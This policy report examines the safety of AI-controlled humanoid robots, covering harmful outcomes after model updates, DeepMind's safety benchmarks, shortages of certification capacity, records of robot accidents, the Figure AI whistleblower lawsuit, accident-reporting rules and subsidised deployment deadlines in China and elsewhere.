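Unlike a worn relay, which endangers the people near one robot, a faulty model update can reach every robot of the same type overnight, so all of them may make the same mistake in the same week. This undermines fleet-wide estimates based on the assumption that robots fail independently.

An update can also increase harm while appearing to be an improvement. Chang's team further trained three vision-language-action models on safe household tasks. All three then completed more of the safe test tasks, which is what a developer would normally check before release. In the hazardous scenes, the share of attempts that caused harm rose from 19% to 35% for π0.5, from 2% to 14% for π0 and from 1% to 11% for OpenVLA. If each of 10,000 robots met one such scene a month, the π0.5 update would raise monthly harmful outcomes from about 1,900 to about 3,500.

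Safety training does not automatically fix this. A safety-trained version of π0.5 from *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a project on the physical safety of robot models, caused harm in 21% of the same scenes, slightly more than the ordinary version.

Since October 2026, several companies have sold access to robot models through the cloud. A factory can therefore change its robots' behaviour by switching supplier or choosing a cheaper model, without changing the hardware. In Zhu's simulated tests, GPT-6 Luna caused harm in 61% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11%. The team did not run Luna on the real arm because it moved unpredictably.

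A monitor that runs separately from the model would still enforce its limits after a bad update, which would prevent some of the resulting collisions. But it would not detect that the robots had started putting cleaning fluid beside food. However, a developer can withdraw a bad update or send out a fix as quickly as it sent the original, whereas replacing a faulty joint in 10,000 robots takes months.

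### What Google DeepMind reports about its robot models

Google DeepMind publishes safety tests alongside its robot models. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first, ASIMOV, which measured whether models understood physical dangers and whether written rules improved their answers. The second version, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), draws on real injury reports and adds limits for particular machines, such as a 20-kilogram lifting limit for a humanoid. The models answered questions about text, images and video, so no robot moved. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, reports that every leading model then available, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, broke such limits at least 30% of the time. Newer models have since replaced those models.

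The third version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. According to Parada, it tests whether a model controlling a robot refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when unsure. These tests are much closer to what a robot does at work than a quiz about injuries. *ARC* argues that the benchmark still does not settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) adds that no benchmark yet measures whether robots do what users want over repeated sessions in real use.

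The technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) lists the layers of DeepMind's safety approach, which include reasoning about the meaning of an action, thinking before moving, and conventional systems such as collision avoidance. DeepMind also runs automated tests to find weaknesses in its models.

Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) prohibits using the model for safety-critical work, including health care, transport and any area where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. Read literally, that excludes a humanoid carrying boxes past a kneeling worker. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that the feature that stops a robot when people approach is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Yet the product page *Gemini Robotics 2* recommends the model for instructing robots in hazardous environments. The recommendation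 is compatible with the restriction if no people are nearby, since sending a robot into a dangerous place can keep people out of it. But a customer who reads only the product page could easily miss the restriction.

### Do ordinary mechanical hazards matter more for now?

Most robots at work today have little chance to make the choices described above. Parada writes that most are pre-programmed or remotely controlled for narrow, repetitive tasks. MERICS finds that China's humanoids mostly do limited jobs in small trials, and that many impressive videos show scripted or remote-controlled machines. In 2026 a humanoid ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, notes that the robot followed a pre-mapped track in its own lane, with a support crew behind it.

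A scripted robot can crush a hand even though it cannot misread an instruction. Some of the harm in tests of advanced models was also mechanical. Zhu's team found that Grok 4.7 struck the tabletop and hit the robot's wrist camera, and that part of the harm it caused came from unstable movement.

This view fits many current deployments. The robots in Beijing's sample plan would work at one station, where a guard and a reliable stop would deal with most of the danger. The open guard door in Ansan was also an ordinary mechanical hazard. A factory inspector with only one day would use it better by checking guards, brakes and falls.

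The argument is weaker outside the factory. China's industry ministry lists shops, restaurants and homes among the places where firms are testing robots, and Japan's safety institute has already considered what happens when children run up to a serving robot. These places change from hour to hour, and the people in them have had no training. Remote control lets a person make the decisions for a while, but recordings of the operator's work also train the models that will replace the operator.

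Today's vision-language-action models also have low harm rates largely because they are incompetent. In Chang's tests, the released models failed at least 79% of the hazardous tasks, and harm rose once further training made them more capable. China's campaign puts robots into workplaces partly to collect the data that would make them more capable.

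## Can testing bodies keep up with the robots?

Testing bodies could probably certify the best-selling humanoids fairly quickly, but not every model on sale or every software update. This shortage of testing capacity is mostly hidden for now because few places require an outside test before a humanoid starts work. It would become apparent if governments required a certificate for sale or subsidy, as Japan is considering.

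### What one certificate involves

If the maker of the box-carrying humanoid applies for a certificate, it sends the testing body drawings, circuit diagrams, a parts list, the user manual and its risk assessment. Engineers then work out what the robot would do if each sensor, cable or chip in its safety functions failed. In the laboratory, they test for electric shock and radio interference, measure how hard the arm hits, and deliberately cause some of the faults. An auditor visits the factory to check that the robots leaving the line match the tested sample, and returns at intervals.

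TÜV Rheinland's Chinese subsidiary followed much the same order in *工业机器人产品认证规则* (2022), its rules for certifying industrial robots under a Wuhu city quality label. The robot standards the rules list cover reliability and accuracy, so a buyer should check which standards a certificate refers to before treating it as evidence of safety.

By a rough industry estimate, testing a humanoid model costs 50,000 to 200,000 dollars and takes three to six months. At the top of that price range, testing adds 25 dollars per robot for a model that sells 8,000 units and 10,000 dollars per robot for one that sells 20.

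Laboratory testing takes up only part of the time needed to certify a robot. *出口商品技术指南——机器人* (2026), an export guide on the Chinese commerce ministry's website, advises exporters to allow three to six months for Mexico's mandatory certificate. The tests take four to eight weeks and the certifier's review another two to four. For surgical robots, according to the guide, US approval takes three to six months if the robot resembles one already on sale, and one to two years for the riskiest devices.

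Testing bodies have to revisit their approvals. EU law requires the notified body to approve any change to an approved safety component that could affect its compliance. Certificates last at most five years, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), guidance that the EU's assessors write for each other. The guidance also confirms that the notified body assesses only a machine's learned safety system. This limits the work in each assessment but leaves the maker to judge what the robot does after the system orders a stop, including whether it falls over.

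### Who does the testing?

| Place | Examples of bodies that test or certify robots | Who owns or funds them |
|---|---|---|
| China | National test centres in Chongqing and Guangzhou; the telecoms laboratory CTTL | Mostly state firms and institutes |
| South Korea | KTL and KTC for electrical safety; KIRIA for pavement robots and, in future, humanoids | KTL and KIRIA are public bodies under the industry ministry; KTC is a non-profit institute |
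| Japan | JQA and JET; the robot safety centre in Tsukuba | Private non-profit certifiers; the state helped to build the Tsukuba centre |
| European Union | TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland and other notified bodies | Mostly private companies, which makers pay |
| United States | UL, CSA and other recognised laboratories | Private organisations, which makers pay |

China has the most testing bodies on paper. It had 1,214 certification bodies in 2025, together covering every kind of product and management system, according to GMT8 Press' *The statistical data on China's certification, accreditation, inspection, and testing* (2026). They earned 59.1 billion yuan and had 4.47 million valid certificates, or about 13,000 yuan (2,000 dollars) per certificate. Even the cheapest humanoid certification in the industry estimate costs about 25 times that, so most of these bodies evidently do much simpler work.

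Far fewer testing bodies handle robots. A testing centre in Chongqing belongs to a state-owned car research institute and describes itself as the only national third-party robot tester in central and western China, according to the Liangjiang New Area Government's *Liangjiang's robot testing company shines at 2026 World Robot Conference* (2026).

China's main label for robots is the voluntary China Robot (CR) mark, which five government bodies set up in 2016. An alliance of testing bodies runs it. In February 2026 the Swiss firm ABB became the first multinational to obtain the mark for its full product range (Zheng, 2026, *ABB 1st MNC to pursue, secure full CR portfolio certification in China*). Certification of humanoids has started with parts. In September 2025 the Guangzhou certifier CRAT issued the first CR certificate for humanoid joints to the component maker ZeroErr.

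In the EU, TÜV SÜD was the first notified body the Commission listed under the new Machinery Regulation. TÜV Rheinland had joined it by April 2025, according to Machinery Market's *TÜV Rheinland officially recognised by EU as 'Notified Body'* (2025), and Intertek expected its designation in late December 2025. Approval takes time because national authorities check each applicant. Ireland's accreditation board requires an on-site assessment before it extends a certifier's approval to the new rules (INAB's *Arrangements for bodies transitioning to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2024)). The notified bodies coordinate through working groups on subjects such as woodworking machines, meat-cutting machines, vehicle lifts and safety components, but they have no group for robots.

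The commercial market may also be highly concentrated. On its sales page *Robotic products testing and certification*, the Swiss company SGS claims 85% of certification projects for industrial and collaborative robots, but gives no year or region for that share. If the figure is even roughly right, a backlog at SGS would delay much of the industry.

### 400 models and 50 teams

A simple estimate shows how far Chinese laboratories might fall short if every humanoid model needed a full certificate. It depends on these assumptions:

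- There are 400 models, the number China's industry ministry says makers have passed, and each needs its own certificate.
- Makers launch about 140 new models a year, twice the rise in the ministry's count during the first half of 2026.
- Each model occupies one test team for three to six months, and passes the first time.
- China has 50 teams able to test humanoids, for example ten laboratories with five teams each. This is a guess, because the Chongqing centre's announcement and the national totals don't give the number of humanoids that laboratories can test.

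| | Three months per model | Six months per model |
|---|---|---|
| Models certified per year | 200 | 100 |
| Time to certify 400 models if makers launch no new ones | 2 years | 4 years |
| Time to clear the backlog with 140 new models a year | Nearly 7 years | Never |

With 100 teams, the figure in the last row would fall to about a year and a half if each model takes three months, and to nearly seven years if each takes six. The estimate doesn't account for teams starting on another robot while they wait for documents, which would shorten these times, or for robots that fail and need retesting, which would lengthen them.

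Retesting updates would take more capacity than issuing the first certificates. If makers updated each of the 400 models every four weeks, and each update took one team a week to retest, the laboratories would need 100 teams for updates alone, twice the assumed total.

Testing bodies are likely to struggle more to find engineers who understand both functional safety and walking robots than to find money. Certifying all 400 models would cost 20 to 80 million dollars, less than 1% of what Chinese certification bodies earn in a year. Laboratories also lack safety standards to test humanoids against. In July 2026 the ministry's humanoid committee was still presenting research on a framework for those standards, according to an interview by 杨 (2026).

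Testing looks much more manageable if laboratories start with the best-selling robots. AgiBot and Unitree shipped about 14,300 of the 19,100 humanoids sold worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). Their share was 75%, up from about 56% in 2025 according to 中国电子报 (2026), which also lists several makers that shipped only a few robots. Testing these two companies' models would therefore cover most of the robots that people meet. A regulator could require a full certificate for models above a sales threshold, and let makers sell small numbers under tighter limits on where the robots work.

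### What happened with medical devices

The EU has already had too few assessors ready as a certification deadline approached. Its 2017 law on medical devices made the rules for notified bodies much stricter, partly because of the scandal over the French company PIP, which had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland had certified the company's quality system without detecting the fraud. Under the new law every notified body had to qualify again, and some dropped out.

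By October 2022 makers had filed 8,120 applications, and the notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. Citeline's *EU Notified Body Figures Demonstrate The Scale And Timing Of Capacity Shortfall* warned that makers that delayed might not get a review before the May 2024 deadline. In March 2023 the EU moved the deadline to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, for makers that applied in time. The number of notified bodies kept growing, and Citeline's *Commission Predicts 43 Notified Bodies Under MDR And 12 Under IVDR* reports that the Commission then expected 43 for medical devices and 12 for diagnostic tests.

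The delay kept useful devices in hospitals, which was probably the right choice once the queue existed. But it also left companies that had paid for early certification with little advantage over those that had waited. Robot makers who remember this have a reason to put off certification and lobby for a similar delay.

The EU's machinery rules create a smaller task, because only a short list of products always needs a notified body. Even so, three features of the new rules could produce a rush in January 2027:

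- The old rules end on 20 January with no overlap, as TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains.
- Makers can use a new certificate only from that date, but its five years run from the day of issue. A maker that got its certificate in July 2026 loses six months of its validity, which is a reason to apply late.
- IBF Solutions reports that the European standards bodies presented the template linking standards to the new regulation only in September 2026. If recognised standards for listed machines such as wood saws are late, their makers will need the same notified bodies as robot makers.

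Some companies assess both machinery and medical devices. DEKRA leads the machinery assessors' woodworking group, and two of its subsidiaries appear in the *Member list on August 4th, 2026* (2026) of TEAM-NB, the medical device assessors' association. Engineers who can audit software are therefore useful to both parts of such a company.

The machinery assessors' guidance eases the pressure by not requiring a body that assesses learned safety systems to become a full notified body under the AI Act as well, though it must meet that act's requirements on independence and competence. Assessors agreed on this guidance before the EU took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk rules in July 2026, so the Commission's coming requirements may change it.

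### Ways around the laboratory

Makers and regulators already have several ways to avoid a full outside test, and not all of them exist because laboratories are busy.

The simplest way to reduce the load on testing bodies is self-declaration, in which manufacturers vouch for their own products. In the United States, the maker of a robot with no wireless functions can declare that it does not cause radio interference, while a robot with Wi-Fi needs a certificate. In the EU, the maker of a humanoid can usually declare the whole machine safe. Self-declaration lets laboratories concentrate on riskier products, but it works only if inspectors check some of the declarations afterwards.

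A maker can also get a robot approved for sale sooner by changing how it describes the product. In Europe, a care robot that touches frail people takes roughly 9 to 12 months to bring to market, or 24 to 36 if the maker claims a medical benefit, even though the robot may touch the patient in exactly the same way. In 2026, several French start-ups are rewording their product descriptions to stay on the shorter path.

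Governments sometimes drop testing requirements. According to the Chinese export guide, India planned to require certification for a wide range of machinery, including industrial and service robots, but withdrew the requirement in January 2026. India kept its rules for parts such as motor controllers and lithium batteries. The guide gives no reason for the withdrawal, but an Indian certificate takes six months on average. Pilot exemptions have a similar effect on a smaller scale, as with the 20 humanoids South Korea let into factories in October. EU authorities could let medical devices with expired certificates stay on sale for a limited time.

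It is harder to notice when a test is less demanding. CAICT's *Leju passed the general ontology test and evaluation of humanoid robots* announces that the Chinese maker Leju was in the first batch to pass an evaluation. "Ontology" here is a mistranslation of the Chinese word for the robot's body. Such a test can show that the hardware works, but it provides little evidence of what the model will do with it.

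Makers also rely on foreign certificates. The Chinese company AiMOGA Robotics used TÜV Rheinland to certify its humanoid Mornine for the EU (*AiMOGA Robot Achieves Full CE Certification for Humanoids*, 2025). The company calls Mornine the first humanoid certified in both hardware and software. The software was certified against a standard on cybersecurity and data protection, so the certificate does not cover whether Mornine would put a box in front of a fire door. A customer outside Europe could easily assume that it covers such behavior.

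The United Arab Emirates goes further and can accept existing international test reports, adding only tests for local differences. This avoids repeating laboratory work, but it leaves any gaps in the original testing unfilled.

### The centre that builds, tests and writes standards

The Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics led the drafting of China's national standard on humanoid movement, and it also makes robots. In January 2026 it opened a pilot-scale test platform with several floors of production lines, as the 1,000th robot came off the lines (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing Welcomes Its First Pilot-Scale Test Platform for Humanoid Robots*, 2026). The platform can produce and test 500 robots a year in pilot runs and manufacture 5,000 a year, according to GMT8 Press, *The 1000th humanoid robot is officially unveiled in Beijing* (2026).

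In August the centre signed an agreement to work with the Chongqing test centre on performance testing, standards and trials in realistic settings. The agreement gives Chongqing's testers access to robots and to people who understand them, but the testers may one day have to fail their partner's products.

The ownership of other testers raises similar questions. A deputy general manager at a subsidiary of SINOMACH, a machinery group owned by the central government, handed over the first CR certificate for humanoid joints. If SINOMACH controls the certifier, it could benefit from the certifier's decisions, because certificates would help it fill its quota of sites under the June campaign.

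Supporters of centres that both promote and test robots have a strong argument that very few people elsewhere have worked with enough humanoids to know how they fail. An independent laboratory that has never seen a robot fall cannot design a good fall test. Japan's care robot project, which funded test methods alongside development, shows that promoters can produce useful tests.

The reply justifies having these centres develop the tests, but not letting them decide who passes. In the EU, a notified body may not design, make or sell the products it assesses. China could separate these roles too by having the Beijing centre publish its methods and lend robots for training, while a laboratory with no robot business issues the results. Publishing how many robots fail would also make it easy to spot a tester that never fails anyone.

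Independence from the state is not enough, because private certifiers depend on fees from the makers they judge, and the PIP case shows that even a well-known one can miss a fraud. Regulators therefore have to inspect the certifiers. Shanghai's market regulator (上海市市场监督管理局) found problems at 48 certification bodies in its 2025 inspections, according to its *关于2025年度认证活动“双随机、一公开”监督检查工作情况的通报* (2025). The inspections covered all sectors, so they don't measure robot testing specifically, but they show how much supervision a large certification market needs.

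### Plans to add capacity

In May 2026, China's market regulator published a draft revision of its rules for approving testing laboratories, which would make approval simpler and rely more on supervision afterwards. This could add testing capacity quickly, but its success would depend on inspectors catching bad tests after the robots are already in use.

Shanghai plans to turn more of its public testing institutes into companies, and wants state-owned testing companies to pay managers at market rates. The city's list of tasks for 2026 also supports a car-testing company's move into AI safety tests. Car laboratories are a sensible source of capacity, since they already measure impacts on the human body and test machines that move among people. The Chongqing robot tester grew out of a car laboratory. The change in pay is riskier, because managers who earn more when business is good have more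 to lose by failing a large customer's product.

Mutual recognition lets one country accept another's tests. China's market regulator has signed 15 such agreements and put forward 84 bodies for international electrical certification schemes, according to SESEC's *China Reports Major Progress in Quality Certification International Cooperation*. China and South Korea already accept each other's electrical safety reports under one of these schemes and can inspect factories on each other's behalf. Thailand has no such agreement with China, so Chinese exporters must send samples to Thai laboratories. Recognition saves the most work where countries already agree on the test, but there is no agreed test for a falling humanoid.

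No plausible number of laboratories could retest every robot each month, so software updates need a different approach. Rules for cars and medical devices offer two models. Under a United Nations regulation, authorities audit how a carmaker manages its updates, and the carmaker must determine whether each update affects anything the authorities have approved. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has been able since 2023 to approve a plan for future changes along with a medical device, and updates that follow the plan need no new application. Its guidance for AI products asks makers to specify the changes they intend, how they will test them and what results they must reach.

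Such a plan would suit a detector that stops the robot when it detects a person. The assessor could keep a secret set of images of kneeling, crouching and half-hidden workers, and the maker could release an update only if the detector missed no more of them than before. A plan for the model that chooses the robot's movements would be much harder to write. If it measured only task success, it would have allowed the further training that made π0.5 more harmful in the tests by Chang and colleagues.

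## What accidents have happened, and who records them?

Regulators have decades of accident records on fenced industrial robots. For humanoids, most of the public evidence comes from press reports, videos and one lawsuit, because the reporting rules predate these robots.

### How conventional robots kill people

*Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) counted 41 deaths in 26 years. Layne, who works for NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, searched a national census of fatal work injuries that draws on death certificates, investigation reports and news stories. The number of deaths hardly changed over the period, although robots became far more common.

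The robot was fixed in place in 34 of the 41 cases. In 32 cases, it hit or crushed the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance, often while the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. These jobs can take a minute or two, so workers are tempted to leave the power on. The descriptions mention a cage, cell or light curtain in only 10 cases, so they can't show how often someone bypassed a guard.

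Two accidents show how guards fail. In 1981 a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Japan went inside the fence of a robot that he had not fully switched off, and its arm pushed him into a grinding machine. Two years later Japan added rules for industrial robots, including the fence rule, to its workplace safety regulations. In the US in 2019, an employee troubleshooting a laser went into the machine and closed the interlocked door, and the robot arm ruptured the employee's intestines (The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*). An interlock stops a robot when the door is open, so it doesn't protect someone who shuts the door from the inside.

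In November 2023 a robot killed a man at a vegetable plant in South Gyeongsang Province, South Korea. He worked for a robotics company and was checking the robot's sensor before a test run. The arm, which stacked boxes of peppers, pressed him against a conveyor belt. Police said the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from a box. It was an ordinary industrial robot, but the suspected failure to recognize a person is also a main worry with robots that use learned control.

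In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 reported accidents that injured robot operators from 2009 to 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. The yearly number ranged from 27 to 49. These figures predate robots controlled by machine learning and are too old to show whether the recent spread of robots working without fences has changed the risk.

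Even the number of deaths depends on what counts as a robot. In 2017 NIOSH put US robot deaths from 1992 to 2015 at 61, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). Layne found a third fewer over a period two years longer, probably because he read each description and dropped cases in which no robot was involved. He thinks he may still have missed some, because the US coding system had no separate code for robots and he had to search by keyword. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* also describes the missing code as an obstacle to counting injuries.

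### Humanoids: what is established and what is only on video

The humanoid incidents below rest on much weaker evidence than Layne's deaths.

| When and where | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025, Tianjin | A Unitree H1 lurched towards a festival crowd and staff pulled it back | Video |
| May 2025, a workshop | A Unitree H1 hanging from a small crane thrashed about, narrowly missing two people | Video |
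| Mid-2025, California | A Figure robot punched a refrigerator beside an employee | Alleged in a lawsuit that the company disputes |
| March 2026, Shanxi | A Unitree G1 swung its arm while dancing and injured a child | Press report |
| Around June 2026, Xinjiang | A Unitree G1 kicked a small boy in the stomach during a martial arts show | Video and press reports |
| August 2026 | A Chinese robot training for a competition hit a wall, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks | Press report |

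The Xinjiang case is the best documented. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reports that the boy leaned in close while the robot was doing a spinning kick, and that he was reportedly not seriously hurt. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". That is plausible, since such shows use programmed moves, and a robot playing back a kick may not react to someone stepping into its path. A barrier in front of the audience would have prevented the injury. The case therefore shows how casually organisers put strong machines next to children, and provides little evidence about learned models.

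Lim puts the force of the kick at about 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram object. ISO/TS 15066, the specification for workspaces that robots share with people, allowed a robot to press on an adult's abdomen with up to 110 newtons, and about twice that in a brief impact. If Lim's figure is right, a kick that could injure a small child's organs would have been within the limit for adult workers.

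Unitree made the robots in at least four of the six cases. This doesn't show that its robots are more dangerous than others, because Unitree is one of the two largest makers and its robots often perform in front of cameras. A robot that hurts someone in a warehouse closed to the public is much less likely to appear in a list like this one. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes the August crash, which shows that a fall can also be an electrical hazard.

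### The Figure AI lawsuit

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the Californian humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court on 21 November 2025. He claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns, and that it had dismissed several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly (Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025)).

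Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* details the allegations. Gruendel says that in July 2025 he ran an impact test in which the robot produced twenty times the force at which people feel pain and, by his calculation, more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He says a malfunctioning robot then punched a steel refrigerator door, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep and narrowly missing an employee. He also accuses Figure of largely abandoning work on an emergency stop button. Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed him for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court.

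The most important allegation for safety oversight may be Gruendel's claim that Figure had no formal safety procedures, risk assessments or system for reporting incidents when he arrived. If that is true, knowledge of near misses at the company would have depended on people's memories, and regulators would have had no records to request later.

The case might never establish how dangerous the robots are. According to the law firm DDG, Gruendel relies on California laws that protect employees from retaliation. One covers employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. Another lets the court presume retaliation if the employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a complaint, though the employer can rebut this. Gruendel could therefore win without proving that the robot can fracture a skull, or lose because the company had other grounds to fire him, even if his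 measurements were right.

His claims remain allegations. *Leader spotlight* (2026), a profile of Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, published by Modern Robotics & A.I. on 6 December, still includes the suit among its main points about him. By mid-2026 Figure had about 740 robots operating, and Adcock planned to lease them to households.

### Who must report what

General workplace and consumer laws set most of the reporting duties that apply to robots.

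| Place | What employers must report | What makers of consumer products must report |
|---|---|---|
| China | Accidents that kill or injure people or cause economic losses, within an hour of the manager hearing of them | Products that may cause death or serious injury, within two working days |
| South Korea | Deaths and the worst accidents at once; injuries that cost three or more days' work within a month | Serious defects, at once |
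| Japan | Deaths and injuries that cost four or more days' work without delay; shorter absences every quarter | Serious accidents, within 10 days |
| European Union | Varies by country; employers must at least list accidents that cost more than three days' work | Accidents that cause death or serious harm, without undue delay |
| United States | Deaths within 8 hours; hospital admissions, amputations and lost eyes within 24 | Defects that could create a substantial hazard, within 24 hours |

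These duties mostly don't cover near misses. If a robot in a factory swings at a worker and misses, the employer generally doesn't have to tell the authorities. Japan requires reports of some accidents in which nobody is hurt, such as the collapse of a crane, but industrial robots are not on the list. A maker of household robots might have to report a near miss if it revealed a serious defect, but the first judgement of whether it did is left to the maker, which would have to pay for the repair.

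The thresholds also affect what researchers can learn. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, a study of the severe injury reports that US employers send to the workplace safety agency OSHA, recommends that measures to limit harm after contact focus on finger amputations. Employers must report every amputation, but they need not report a concussion if the hospital sends the worker home the same day. The public database also leaves out most private employers in states that run their own safety agencies, including Michigan, which tied with Ohio for the most robot deaths in Layne's study. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* also recommends more structured and detailed descriptions of each accident.

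None of the employers' duties in the table includes reporting which version of the model or software the robot was running. An inspector may be able to get that information from the maker, if the maker kept it. The EU's logs of safety software will only partly help, and China's standard on data recording is still a proposal.

Some organisations outside government keep their own records of incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that logged the Figure case in an entry titled *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), with an AI-generated summary. The Machine Record, a private register, separates cases documented by a regulator or court from cases based on news reports, which must come from two independent outlets. Both record only incidents that someone else has already published.

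### What US car regulators ask for

The United States collects much better data on self-driving cars, which also run on learned models among people who never agreed to take part. Since June 2021, an order from the road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes. Under the 2025 version of the order, they have five days to report the most serious crashes and can report lesser ones monthly. The form has fields for the software version and the circumstances of the crash, though companies can ask NHTSA not to publish the version.

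The order applies to the companies that build and run the automated system, and those companies have the recordings. But the workplace rules for robots rely on the employer, which may be a small foundry with no access to the model's logs.

NHTSA has also enforced the order. In October 2023 a driverless car run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise's first reports left out the dragging, and NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million. But the order has two weaknesses that a version for robots should avoid. It excludes near misses, and it does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

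### Recalls and insurance

A recall can reveal a dangerous defect before it injures anyone. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, which made the fault public even though the remedy was an update. US law treats a safety defect in a car's software like one in its brakes. No US agency has the same recall power over factory robots, because OSHA regulates employers rather than manufacturers. A humanoid maker could therefore send a factory an update to stop its robots from hitting people and not announce that the robots had hit anyone.

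Authorities can order recalls of household robots or publicise them, for example through Safety Gate, the EU's public list of dangerous products. Such lists will become more useful as humanoids move into homes, but only if each notice includes the AI model version as well as the hardware.

Insurers hear about injuries that employers need not report to a safety agency, because a worker who misses a day or needs stitches may still make a claim. They also gain financially from knowing which robots are dangerous. South Korea's compulsory insurance for sandbox trials and pavement robots could give insurers there a record of claims. But insurers usually treat claims data as confidential, and a claim coded "crushed hand" may not identify the robot. Insurers also have little past data for setting humanoid premiums, so a high premium may reflect uncertainty more than danger.

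### How many hours would a useful accident rate need?

Accident rates for conventional robots provide a rough benchmark. South Korea had very roughly 200,000 industrial robots in use on average between 2009 and 2019, so its 369 accidents work out to about one reported injury a year for every 6,000 robots. The United States had perhaps 150,000 on average over the period Layne studied, which gives about one death a year for every 100,000 robots.

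By the rule used earlier for failure rates, a fleet must operate without an accident for about three times the benchmark exposure to show with 95% confidence that it is no more dangerous than the benchmark. For injuries that is 18,000 robot-years, or 36 million hours if each robot works 2,000 hours a year. For deaths it is 300,000 robot-years, or 600 million hours.

| Fleet | Time needed without a reported injury | Time needed without a death |
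|---|---|---|
| South Korea's first 20 humanoids | 900 years | 15,000 years |
| 1,700 robots South Korea plans to buy | Nearly 11 years | About 176 years |
| 10,000 humanoids in China | Nearly 2 years | 30 years |
| 350,000 robots in Japan by 2030 | Less than 3 weeks | About 10 months |

These times are optimistic, because once an injury occurs, the fleet needs more hours to show the same thing. The comparison also assumes that humanoids work no closer to people than fenced arms do, but most governments are funding them to work closer. A year without reported injuries among China's 10,000 humanoids would therefore be weak evidence that they are as safe as ordinary industrial robots, even if every employer reported honestly.

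Counting near misses would shorten the wait. If they were 30 times as common as injuries (an illustrative figure), it would take about three weeks to test whether a fleet of 10,000 robots had a near-miss rate below the level corresponding to the injury benchmark. That would be soon enough to stop a bad model update, provided that the robots recorded near misses automatically and the maker had to hand over the data.

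## Do subsidised deadlines weaken safety checks?

Subsidised deadlines probably weaken the checks on robots before they start work, because the robots can arrive before anyone has written rules for testing them. But national programs also pay for test methods, standards and shared test sites, which can make later checks stricter. Few humanoids have worked for long, so most of the evidence on robots concerns incentives. China has a longer record with driver assistance in cars, which allows a better test of both claims.

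### Dates for robots and dates for rules

| Place | Robots due at work | Matching safety rules due | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | End of 2026: regular work in representative settings and capacity to deploy 10,000 | Mid-2028 at the earliest: nine proposed mandatory standards | About a year and a half or more |
| South Korea | During 2027: about 1,700 state-bought robots | Humanoid guideline in draft, no known date | Unknown |
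| Japan | 2030: 350,000 robots (draft plan), some of them within one or two years | Certification scheme and new workplace requirements, no known date | Unknown |
| European Union | No target | 20 January 2027: Machinery Regulation; by 2 August 2028: AI requirements for machinery | None to measure |
| United States | No target | None specific to robots that learn | None to measure |

China's gap will probably be longer than the table suggests. The industry ministry (MIIT) began drafting a mandatory standard for driver assistance in 2024, and the standard takes effect on 1 January 2027, two to three years later. At that pace, humanoid standards begun around the end of 2026 would take effect between late 2028 and late 2029.

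The length of a gap does not show how many people it puts at risk. Ten thousand robots working behind barriers for 18 months could endanger fewer people than a hundred robots in care homes. Subsidies are not the only cause of gaps, since the United States has no deployment target but also lacks such rules.

### How a deadline can weaken a check

A quota gives officials a reason to count robots and sites. Each of the ten provinces and cities in China's campaign must find at least 20 uses for robots, according to Trivium China's *Beijing turns SOEs into humanoid robot test beds* (2026). Central state firms add about a thousand sites, for a total of roughly 1,200, from which the ministry hopes to get 100 valuable uses. The reporting form posted by the Beijing Municipal Government has no column for safety tests or accidents. Its instructions count near-identical sites at different firms as one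 use. This stops provinces from padding their totals but pushes them towards many different tasks, each of which needs its own risk assessment.

Once a design passes its trial, it spreads quickly. The ministry calls this approach "verify one, deploy a batch" in its explanation of the campaign, *实景实训推动人形机器人从“能用”跨越到“好用”* (2026). The consultancy China Policy, in *Real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment*, interprets the quotas as a way for the state to scale up robots rather than as another demonstration program. As with South Korea's small-factory trials, any hazard that the first test misses would spread with the design.

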